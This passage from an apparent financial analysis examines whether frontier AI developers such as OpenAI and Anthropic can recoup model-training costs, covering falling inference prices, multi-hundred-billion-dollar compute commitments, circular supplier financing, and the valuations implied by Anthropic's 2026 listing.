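They based their revenue estimate on July, OpenAI's first month with revenue above $1 billion, and on its run-rate of more than $20 billion at the end of the year. They took total inference spending for 2025 and assumed that it rose and fell with revenue. As their best guess, they assigned 40% of stock compensation to running the models and 60% to research, the same split as for compute. After varying the assumptions, they put the gross margin between 25% and 45% and the operating margin before research between −30% and 10%. These margins exclude Microsoft's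 share of revenue, which at 20% would have cost another $1.2 billion.

The researchers then charged to GPT-5 only what OpenAI spent on research in the four months between the April release of o3, its previous reasoning model, and the launch of GPT-5. They estimated this spending at about $5 billion. GPT-5's gross profit of $2 billion covered 40% of it.

OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked three months after the revision, show a higher gross margin for the year than Epoch AI assumed, but also higher research spending, at $19.2 billion instead of $15 billion. With the audited margin and Epoch AI's method, the gross profit rises to about $2.6 billion and the research bill to $6.7 billion. GPT-5 would have covered 39% of its cost, almost the same share as before.

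The choice to count four months of research matters more. The cost would be higher if it included earlier work that contributed to GPT-5, and lower if it left out some of the research from April to August that will help later models. Assuming a longer gap between spending and sales would also lower the cost, because OpenAI's research budget was smaller a year earlier. At the 2.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI assumes, four months of research a full year before GPT-5's sales would have cost about $2.9 billion, which is still more than the $2 billion gross profit.

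Counting the cost of free users as marketing would also make the shortfall much smaller. At a 66% margin, gross profit would be about $4 billion, compared with $5 billion. But OpenAI would still have had to pay for the free users.

Epoch AI also extended the test to GPT-5.2. By early March 2026, the combined gross profit had reached about $4 billion, while the development cost had risen to over $7 billion. The researchers thought another three months of sales might be enough to break even, but at February's gross profit of $700 million, it would have taken more than four months.

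### A rough test on Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts support Amodei's argument better. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion. It spent at most $3.0 billion on compute to serve customers and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships, which left at least $10.1 billion. Its entire compute bill for 2025, including inference, was $7.3 billion. The models it developed in 2025 therefore seem to have earned back the cost of their compute within six months.

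This test is too generous, because some models that Anthropic sold in the spring also depended on work done in early 2026. Adding all research compute from the first half of the year raises the bill to about $13.3 billion, which is more than the $10.1 billion. But that total is too high, because much of the work was for models that customers could not yet use. If serving customers took the same share of compute in the third quarter as in the first half, and selling to them took the same share of revenue, Anthropic had another $10.4 billion left by the end of September. Together, the two amounts would cover the full $13.3 billion, but not all of the researchers' pay as well.

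The two companies' results differ mainly because Anthropic's sales grew very fast after it had done the research. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was two and a half times its revenue for all of 2025. Anthropic was therefore earning money from a model it had developed when its business was much smaller, and this advantage will shrink as growth slows.

### When the argument fails

GPT-5 had too little time to pay for itself. Its gross profit of about $0.5 billion a month would have taken ten months to cover $5 billion of research, but GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months. Epoch AI notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and compares frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly.

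Free alternatives can also shorten a model's life. Dubach points out that if open-weight models match a $10 billion model within six months, customers may stop paying a premium for it before it has earned back its cost. In a review of its research from 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Larger open models, which need a data centre, are presumably closer.

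Competition also weakens the idea that training the next model is an investment in growth. If the developer in the example had trained nothing in its second year, it would have reported a profit of $3 billion. But if its customers would then have left for a rival's better model, part of the $5 billion it spent on training went toward keeping its existing revenue. If the developer has to spend that money every year to keep its customers, it can't treat it as a one-off cost.

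There is some evidence that frontier developers are in this position. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and move work between them as new releases change which is better. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to stronger competing models. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to do its own AI research.

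However, competition between a few large companies does not always eliminate their profits. Epoch AI suggests that developers could specialise, as Anthropic has done with programming, or build products that customers find hard to leave. Anthropic's existing customers have greatly increased their spending so far, which would be unlikely if most of them switched developers whenever a new model was released.

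A profit-and-loss account for one successful model also leaves out research that never becomes a product. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on each of three projects, abandons two, and earns $2 billion from the third after paying for inference. The third project made a profit of $1 billion, but the three together lost $1 billion. Charging all the failed research to the current model would be too strict, because researchers can use what they learned from it in later models, but the developer still has to pay for it from the sales of some model.

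A developer also cannot always stop spending when a model disappoints. Anthropic typically signs contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead, which Strauss and O'Reilly compare to an airline leasing aircraft before it knows how many seats it will fill. The developer can move chips from training to inference, but that helps only if customers want more inference.

### How fast prices are falling

A model also has to earn back its training cost while the price of what it can do is falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of a given level of performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five standard tests covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level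 science for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

Prices fall fastest for new abilities. The cost of achieving a given score drops by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge extra for something no other model can do, until rivals catch up. If a model's price fell by the average 47% a quarter and it did the same amount of work each quarter, its first-year revenue would be about half what it would be at a steady price.

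The exact rate of decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year, on a mathematics competition, to 1,000-fold. Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of the work that customers pay for. The figures are also mostly prices rather than developers' costs, so part of the fall could come from developers accepting lower profits. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) describes current prices as subsidised and compares them to the low prices Amazon used to build its customer base.

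Anthropic's accounts show a much smaller effect. According to Nolan, the company told investors that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, and would have risen by about $6.0 billion with the same usage and no cuts. The cuts therefore reduced revenue growth by a tenth and third-quarter revenue by about 3%.

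A fall of 3% in a quarter is much smaller than 47%, probably because the two figures measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the price of a fixed level of ability, while many of Anthropic's customers move to the newest model and pay a similar price for better work. A developer that stays ahead can keep its prices fairly steady, which is another reason it has to keep training.

Still, $600 million was slightly more than Anthropic's $567 million operating loss for the quarter. At the old prices and with the same usage, Anthropic would have roughly broken even. But the lower prices probably caused some of that usage, so the cuts may have cost less than $600 million or even paid for themselves.

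In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks the trend makes open-weight models less of a threat, because frontier developers are also making each level of performance cheaper. That may help them keep customers, but it does not protect their profits if they have to pass on all the savings to do so.

### When cheaper inference raises profit

Cheaper inference raises a developer's profit if the developer can keep its prices up or if lower prices bring in enough extra work. The table shows a hypothetical developer that sells 100 jobs at $10 each, spends $4 a job on inference, and then halves that cost.

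| Case | Price per job | Inference cost per job | Jobs | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the saving | $10 | $4 | 100 | $600 |
| Price stays the same | $10 | $2 | 100 | $800 |
| Price halves | $5 | $2 | 100 | $300 |
| Price halves, usage doubles | $5 | $2 | 200 | $600 |
| Price halves, usage triples | $5 | $2 | 300 | $900 |

If the next model costs $500 to train, the developer could afford it before the saving but not after a price cut that brought in no new work. Its gross margin would be 60% in both cases, so the percentage would not show the problem. The developer has to cover training with dollars of gross profit, and training costs the same however cheaply the finished model runs.

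Whether a developer keeps a saving as profit or passes it on to customers depends partly on whether its rivals have the same saving. Google's own chips may let it run models more cheaply than its rivals, and it could keep the difference as profit. If every developer adopts the same improvement, competition will probably force them to pass most of the saving on to customers.

So far, usage is rising faster than computing costs are falling, so total spending keeps going up, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Agents that work for hours on a single request are one reason. OpenAI's price cuts in the third quarter also coincided with much faster revenue growth, though new models contributed to that.

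Extra usage adds less profit when compute is scarce. Suppose the invented developer halves its price and triples its sales, but has to rent chips for the additional 200 jobs at three times the usual cost. It makes $3 on each of the first 100 jobs and loses $1 on each of the others, so its gross profit is $100 instead of the $900 it would have made at the usual cost. Anthropic's third quarter was similar in some ways, with lower prices, much higher usage and $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute, although some of that compute went to research.

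## Contracts and investments that tie suppliers to developers

A developer that spends more than its customers pay needs investors to cover the difference, and much of that money goes to cloud companies and chip makers. Revenue covered 38% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined operating costs in 2025. That share rose to 66% in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because Anthropic had come close to breaking even. The largest suppliers could lose the revenue that investors fund and still report healthy profits. Their future revenue is less secure, because the two developers may account for over 40% of the work that Amazon and Microsoft have under contract.

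### OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, seen from both sides

OpenAI had $17.2 billion of expenses with Microsoft in 2025, or $132 for every $100 of its revenue. The table breaks this total down by category, using the leaked accounts that Zitron published.

| Heading in OpenAI's accounts | Expenses to Microsoft | Share of OpenAI's total under that heading |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $10.59 billion | 55% |
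| Cost of revenue | $6.05 billion | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | $0.53 billion | 9% |
| General and administrative | $0.04 billion | 3% |
| Total | $17.2 billion | 51% |

Zitron believes the research expenses were mostly for training. If so, over 60% of what OpenAI spent with Microsoft went to developing models rather than serving users.

Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 shows revenue of $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI, including Azure services and its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*. This total should differ from the one for OpenAI's spending with Microsoft, because the two reporting years overlap only from July to December 2025. The totals are consistent if that spending was growing by about 40% every six months.

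This growth appears to have continued. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, so it would have spent about as much with Microsoft as it took in from all its customers.

Microsoft receives some of this money after a delay. OpenAI owed it about $3.7 billion at the end of 2025 and $6 billion in June 2026, each equal to roughly three months' purchases. Microsoft had already counted most of those sums as revenue and would have to write them off if OpenAI could not pay.

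The $10 billion is 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter, but Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI sales at about 70%. That implies total AI sales of around $34 billion in the year to June, with about $10 billion from other customers.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase commitments, signed promises to buy future capacity, appear to have grown quickly. A draft of its prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026 listed at least $518 billion, Dina reports. Later amendments listed $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November.

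Part of the rise comes from counting more kinds of contract. The September figure covered six partners, while the November totals cover purchases and leases generally. They include an estimated $451.2 billion for leases Anthropic had signed that had not yet begun, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). Some of the rest comes from new deals. AIStockWire traced $245 billion of contracts that Anthropic signed or amended after June.

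The table shows the largest commitments. The minimums come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The terms for SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that now includes xAI, come from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The Broadcom figure is from the September draft.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
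| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161 billion | Not given | It still owes the rent |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | It can cancel from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It still owes the minimum |

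If Anthropic bought only $90 billion of services from Google by 2033, for example, it would owe another $31.3 billion for unused capacity, subject to some adjustments. Anthropic can end the Google, Amazon and Microsoft agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement that Microsoft has failed to deliver.

The SpaceXAI deal is large but easy to cancel. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, almost as much as its entire compute bill in the third quarter. But either company can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards. SpaceXAI could withdraw the capacity on the same notice, so neither company can safely base its plans on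 the deal.

Some of the other commitments may also be cancelled or never take effect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, comes from agreements that include termination rights or depend on conditions such as the supplier obtaining financing and permits. But the total excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price. Most of that is for Google's chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031.

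Anthropic can afford the first year of its compute commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could have paid even if sales had fallen sharply.

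Whether Anthropic can afford the payments in later years depends on its revenue growth. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. As calculated earlier, Anthropic could break even in the third quarter only by keeping compute below 55% of revenue. At that ratio, it would need about $213 billion of revenue a year to cover the later payments, three times its present rate.

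Anthropic's customers have committed to very little compared with what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It has been offering lower token prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would shift some of the risk to them.

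Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can meet its obligations if demand disappoints. This policy is sensible, but its value depends on how accurate the forecasts are. That year's scenario was clearly not too optimistic, because Anthropic's revenue then grew so fast that the company ran short of compute. It has since signed far larger contracts based on forecasts that outsiders cannot check.

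### What OpenAI has promised to pay

OpenAI has committed to $730.4 billion of computing contracts, according to a November 2026 count by AIStockWire based on suppliers' filings and company announcements. The Amazon figure in the table is Amazon's $248 billion total from OpenAI and Anthropic minus Anthropic's $110 billion.

| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion |
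| Microsoft | $250 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion |
| CoreWeave and the chip maker Cerebras | $42.4 billion |

AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including some that set only an upper limit, so OpenAI may pay less. OpenAI can cancel part of the CoreWeave and Cerebras contracts. The cancellation terms of the other $688 billion in contracts are not public, so they may be as strict as Anthropic's or much looser.

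The same tally, which excludes leases of data-centre space, puts Anthropic's commitments at $671.5 billion. On this narrower measure, OpenAI has larger commitments than Anthropic and much less revenue to pay for them. Its commitments equal about 18 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, compared with about 10 years for Anthropic.

### How much of the backlog comes from two customers

A developer's commitment appears in its supplier's accounts as backlog. The table compares three suppliers' total backlogs at the end of September 2026 with the two developers' contracts. Microsoft's backlog comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) and Amazon's from Sean. CoreWeave's contract with Anthropic comes from Cape Fear Advisors.

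| Supplier | Backlog | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $250 billion | $44.9 billion | 44% |
| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion | $138 billion | $110 billion | 43% |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion | Up to $42.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 37% |

These shares are upper limits, because the suppliers have already delivered part of some contracts. CoreWeave's share is probably well below 37%, since the $42.4 billion also includes OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. CoreWeave's other large customers include Microsoft and Meta, which can pay from the profits of their older businesses.

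Microsoft's backlog would hardly have grown over the past year without OpenAI and Anthropic. It rose by 73%, or about $286 billion. The $250 billion commitment OpenAI signed in October 2025 and the contract Anthropic signed the following month add up to slightly more than that increase.

Oracle depends most heavily on OpenAI. Its backlog was $523 billion in November 2025, so a $300 billion contract with OpenAI would have been 57% of it. Oracle would still owe its lenders if OpenAI could not pay.

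Google's position looks safer. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum commitment is about $16.5 billion a year, or 13% of Google Cloud's current annualized revenue. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each supplier at 4.1% of total revenue for Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon. But the share is about 39% for Broadcom and for Akamai, an internet-services company, and 63% for SpaceX. For the British AI cloud company Nscale, the commitment is 23 times current revenue.

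A contract that the developer cannot cancel entitles the supplier to payment, but the developer may be unable to pay. A cloud company could then rent the capacity to someone else, but probably at a low price, because a large developer is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak and other companies also have spare chips.

### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from it. This can make the supplier's profit look better than its cash flow, because the supplier does not record the investment as an expense.

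Suppose a chip maker buys $100 of shares in a developer, which spends the $100 on chips that cost $25 to make. The chip maker reports a $75 profit, even though it has paid out $125 and received only $100. It also owns the shares, which could be worth far more than $100 if the developer does well. If the developer fails, the chip maker has to write them off and has lost $25 overall.

NVIDIA's deal with Anthropic and Microsoft follows a longer route:

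1. In November 2025, NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.
2. Anthropic received a portion of the money in its February 2026 funding round, in exchange for shares.
3. Anthropic pays Microsoft for compute. The minimum has since grown to $44.9 billion, under a term that began in November 2026.
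4. Microsoft buys servers for Azure, many of them with NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA books those sales as revenue.

Only part of NVIDIA's money would return to it in this way. The invented cloud company described earlier spent $300 on servers that brought in $700 of rent over five years. At that ratio, if Anthropic spent NVIDIA's whole $10 billion on rent, that rent would pay for about $4.3 billion of servers. At a 75% margin, NVIDIA would earn a gross profit of about $3.2 billion on them. The deal makes sense for NVIDIA only if its Anthropic shares hold their value or Anthropic later buys much more with money from other sources.

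Other suppliers have offered Anthropic larger sums. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, Zinner reports. Amazon bought $5 billion and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, or promises to pay later, in place of rent for chips. The table compares the most each supplier could provide under these agreements with what Anthropic has promised to spend.

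| Supplier | Financing, at most | Anthropic's commitment | Share it could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $30 billion | $121.3 billion | 25% |
| Amazon | $20 billion | $110.0 billion | 18% |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA | $15 billion | $44.9 billion (Microsoft) | 33% |
| Broadcom | $42 billion | About $161 billion | 26% |
| Total | $107 billion | About $437 billion | 24% |

Anthropic would therefore need to get at least three-quarters of the money from other sources, which makes it hard to argue that the suppliers are simply paying themselves. But their financing is large enough to let Anthropic sign bigger contracts than it otherwise could.

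The funding might also disappear when Anthropic most needed it. Google can defer part of its investment if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon is investing in $5 billion installments as it and Anthropic reach targets for computing capacity.

Broadcom's notes are the most direct case of a supplier lending a customer the money to pay it. Anthropic can use the notes only for rent and can never draw cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). They carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it. If Anthropic put off $100 of rent for five years, it would owe $156. Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of debt owed by a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could lose its rent and have to cover that company's loans.

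Microsoft booked $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and less than half of that could have been Microsoft's own investment coming back. Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion by then, so even if OpenAI had spent all of it on Azure in that one year, the rest had to come from OpenAI's customers and its other investors.

### How stakes in developers move suppliers' net income

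Suppliers also report gains and losses on the shares and notes they hold. Microsoft has generally recorded a share of OpenAI's losses instead of adjusting its stake to market value. The table shows the effect on Microsoft's net income. The figures come from Xinhua and three of the company's results statements: Microsoft (2026) for the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft for the first quarter of 2026 and Microsoft (2026) for the second.

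| Quarter | Net income | Effect of OpenAI | Net income without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $27.7 billion | −$3.1 billion | $30.8 billion |
| October–December 2025 | $38.5 billion | +$7.6 billion | $30.9 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $31.8 billion | −$0.01 billion | $31.8 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $35.8 billion | +$0.5 billion | $35.3 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $36.6 billion | +$0.2 billion | $36.4 billion |

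Microsoft's net income jumped by 39% at the end of 2025 and then fell by 17%. Excluding the effect of OpenAI, it rose slowly throughout. Microsoft recorded a $7.6 billion gain from OpenAI in the quarter when OpenAI changed its legal structure.

OpenAI was still losing money despite the small figures for 2026. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and its share of OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss would be about $3.6 billion. Something must have offset that loss, most likely gains that Microsoft recorded when new investors paid higher prices for OpenAI's shares.

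Microsoft's adjusted profit leaves out only the effect of OpenAI, so it can still include gains on other AI companies. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* reports a $3.2 billion gain on Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026. That figure may be unreliable, because the same article puts the gain on OpenAI at $3.4 billion, while Microsoft itself reported $480 million.

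The effect on Amazon is much larger. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, with $146.2 billion in convertible notes and $92.5 billion in shares. The rise in Anthropic's value caused most of Anthropic's $66.3 billion net loss in the second quarter. Because Amazon revalues the notes every quarter, the same rise also contributed to Amazon's $53.4 billion of other income.

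Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion on the same day, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Some difference is normal because Amazon holds the notes and Anthropic issued them, but this one is almost as large as AWS's quarterly operating income of $17.8 billion.

Alphabet's accounts are harder to interpret because it attributes its gains largely to "a private company" that it does not name. Its stake in Anthropic probably produced a large part of those gains, but outsiders cannot separate that part from the gains on Alphabet's other holdings.

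### The comparison with telecom suppliers

Critics compare these deals with those of telecom suppliers around 2000. Lucent and Nortel, which made telephone and internet equipment, lent young network companies the money to buy it. The sales looked like ordinary growth until the customers ran out of money. Winstar, which Lucent had financed, went bankrupt in 2001. Suppliers simultaneously lost future orders and much of what they had lent. Newsquawk makes a similar point about Microsoft and OpenAI, calling the relationship "related-party circularity".

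The usual reply is that final demand for AI is real and growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, according to Nolan. The chips are also in use, unlike many of the cables that network companies laid in the late 1990s, which carried no traffic for years. In November 2026, short-term rents for new AI chips were about three times the break-even level.

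This reply is strong evidence that the present revenue is real, but weaker evidence about contracts that run into the 2030s. Internet traffic was also roughly doubling each year around 2000, and the network companies still failed because they had built for even faster growth and prices collapsed. Demand for AI could keep rising and still fall short of what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay.

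Of these suppliers, Broadcom resembles Lucent most closely, because it lends a customer the money to buy its product. Google, Amazon and Microsoft mainly bought shares or notes that convert into shares. They could lose a great deal if a developer failed, but their large profits from other businesses make them much less likely to fail as a result.

### How much of the money comes from customers

Nobody can trace a dollar from an investor or a customer through a developer's bank account to a supplier. But the developer's revenue is the most that customers can have contributed to its spending.

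| Developer and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Costs that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $23.5 billion | 43% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

In the third quarter, revenue covered about 48% of OpenAI's costs and all of Anthropic's, excluding stock-based pay and Anthropic's donation charge. Anthropic's operations also generated more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, which Tully counts among the company's main strengths. Customers have therefore funded almost all of Anthropic's payments to suppliers in 2026, even though it has raised huge sums from investors.

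The simplest way to divide OpenAI's bills between customers and investors is to assume that customers paid the same share of each one. On that assumption, customers paid $6.6 billion of the $17.2 billion of expenses to Microsoft in 2025, and investors paid $10.6 billion. The split is the same if investors paid for research and customers paid for the rest. In the third quarter of 2026, investors' part of the $10 billion would have been about $5.7 billion, or 6% of Microsoft's revenue.

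Some of OpenAI's revenue also came from its investors. In 2025, SoftBank paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, which together made up 9% of its revenue. Without these payments, revenue would have covered 35% of OpenAI's costs instead of 38%. Excluding sales to start-ups that buy tokens with their own investors' money would lower the figure further, but no accounts show how much those start-ups spend.

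OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined operating loss of about $14 billion in the third quarter. Even if NVIDIA had received all of that money, it would have been only 13% of the company's latest quarterly data-centre revenue. But NVIDIA's sales also depend on how much work cloud companies expect to do later, because they buy chips in advance. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet had $172.5 billion of capital expenditure in the quarter, over four times the two developers' total operating costs. If doubts about OpenAI's or Anthropic's future payments led the three companies to cut that spending by 25%, their suppliers would lose about $43 billion of orders a quarter, three times the developers' present losses.

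## What share and bond prices assume about future earnings

Stock-market investors also bet on the developers' future revenue. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, although it had made an operating loss so far that year. Two weeks later it was worth about $1.4 trillion. For investors to earn 10% a year from that price, its revenue would have to grow about sevenfold in ten years and its profit margin rise far above today's. Lenders to the AI cloud company CoreWeave have been more doubtful. In October, one of its bonds briefly yielded more than 16%.

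### Why a company without profits can be worth a trillion dollars

A share entitles its owner to part of whatever a company pays out in future. Investors value a payment less the longer they have to wait for it, so they discount it at the yearly return they require, r. If a company will pay its shareholders D1 next year, D2 the year after and so on, it is worth:

Value = D1/(1 + r) + D2/(1 + r)^2 + D3/(1 + r)^3 + …

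The valuation formula does not include past profit, though investors use past profit to make their forecasts. A company that pays shareholders nothing for five years and then $10 a year forever is worth $62 today to an investor who requires a 10% annual return.

If investors start to require a 12% return, the same company is worth $47, a fall of 24% with no change in its prospects. A company that already pays $10 a year would lose 17% of its value, falling from $100 to $83. Developers' shares are especially sensitive to interest rates because most of the profit investors hope for is years away. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) warn that rising yields on government debt could lower the value of AI companies in this way.

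### Values compared with sales and profits

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, well below the $1.8–2.0 trillion that Tully had said investors expected in October. The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, which valued the company at $2.01 trillion, and closed that day at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. By 2 December the value was $1.4 trillion, Dina reports. Anthropic's long-term prospects probably did not worsen by 30% between the opening on 19 November and 2 December, so its market value on any one day is only a rough guide to what investors expect.

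Press reports also give different valuations of Anthropic at almost the same share price. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, uses a closing price of $97, close to the Associated Press figure. The $1.3 trillion valuation implies about 13.4 billion shares, and the higher valuation implies about 18.0 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and other investors have a right to receive later. It is better for judging the price because those people will also own part of any future profit.

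OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is an asking price. Dina reports that OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at that valuation, and that it has scaled back the funding round and given investors more time to decide. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list its shares at a lower valuation unless sentiment about AI improves quickly.

The table compares these values with revenue and net income in each company's latest quarter, multiplied by four. NVIDIA's value is from 19 November.

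| Company | Value | Revenue, annualised | Value divided by revenue | Net income, annualised | Value divided by net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 trillion | $68 billion | 21 | Loss | None |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (asking price) | $40 billion | 31 | Loss | None |
| NVIDIA | $3.6 trillion | $463 billion | 8 | $261 billion | 14 |

OpenAI looks much more expensive than Anthropic relative to sales. If it recorded partner sales as Anthropic does, though, its asking price would be about 22 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI still has far larger losses for a similar price. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another".

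NVIDIA's share price is 14 times net income, which is low for a company whose operating income has more than doubled in a year. At that price, $100 of shares represents about $7 of annual profit. If NVIDIA paid all its profit to shareholders, the profit would have to grow by only about 3% a year for them to earn 10% a year. Investors therefore seem to doubt that the current profit will last. The 14% fall after the report of an SEC inquiry would have lowered the share price to about 12 times net income.

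### What $1.4 trillion requires of Anthropic

Investors can also start from a price and work out what a company must earn to justify it. Let V be the value today, r the required yearly return, n the number of years, P the price investors will then pay for each dollar of yearly profit, and m the net profit margin. If the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares, the revenue it needs in year n is:

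Revenue = V × (1 + r)^n / (P × m)

For investors to earn 10% a year over ten years, Anthropic's value would have to grow from $1.4 trillion to $3.63 trillion. If the company were then valued at 25 times its annual profit, that profit would have to be about $145 billion. At a net margin of 30%, it would need annual revenue of about $484 billion, or seven times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

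Some companies already operate on this scale. Microsoft's net income in its latest quarter was equivalent to $146 billion a year, and its value of $3.8 trillion was about 26 times that. NVIDIA's revenue is now $463 billion a year. Within ten years, Anthropic would therefore have to match Microsoft's current profit, on slightly more than NVIDIA's current revenue. Inflation would make this somewhat easier.

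The result depends heavily on the margin and on the price investors will pay for each dollar of profit. The table shows the revenue Anthropic would need in ten years, with the multiple of its present revenue in brackets.

| Price per dollar of yearly profit | 20% net margin | 30% net margin | 40% net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $1,210 billion (18) | $807 billion (12) | $605 billion (9) |
| $25 | $726 billion (11) | $484 billion (7) | $363 billion (5) |
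| $35 | $519 billion (8) | $346 billion (5) | $259 billion (4) |

A price of $15 per dollar of profit is close to what investors pay for NVIDIA now. Paying $25 in 2036 would make sense only if investors still expected strong growth from Anthropic after its revenue had risen sevenfold. The 30% margin is also far from certain, since Anthropic's best quarter so far had an operating margin of 8%, before tax. The required return matters less. With the other assumptions unchanged, Anthropic would need revenue of $403 billion for an 8% return and $580 billion for 12%.

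New shares raise the target because they divide the same profit among more owners. If Anthropic's share count grew by 2% a year, the company would need $590 billion of revenue instead of $484 billion. Share-based pay alone would have a much smaller effect, since at the third quarter's rate it costs Anthropic about $4.4 billion a year, or 0.3% of the company's value. Selling shares to pay for computing could dilute owners much more, though the money raised might also help produce the extra profit.

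Anthropic's cash could lower its revenue target. It had $131.9 billion in September and raised another $81.3 billion from its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If it never had to spend that money, investors would be paying about $1.19 trillion for the business itself, and the target would fall to about $410 billion. But Anthropic has promised to buy about $900 billion of computing, so it will probably spend much of the cash.

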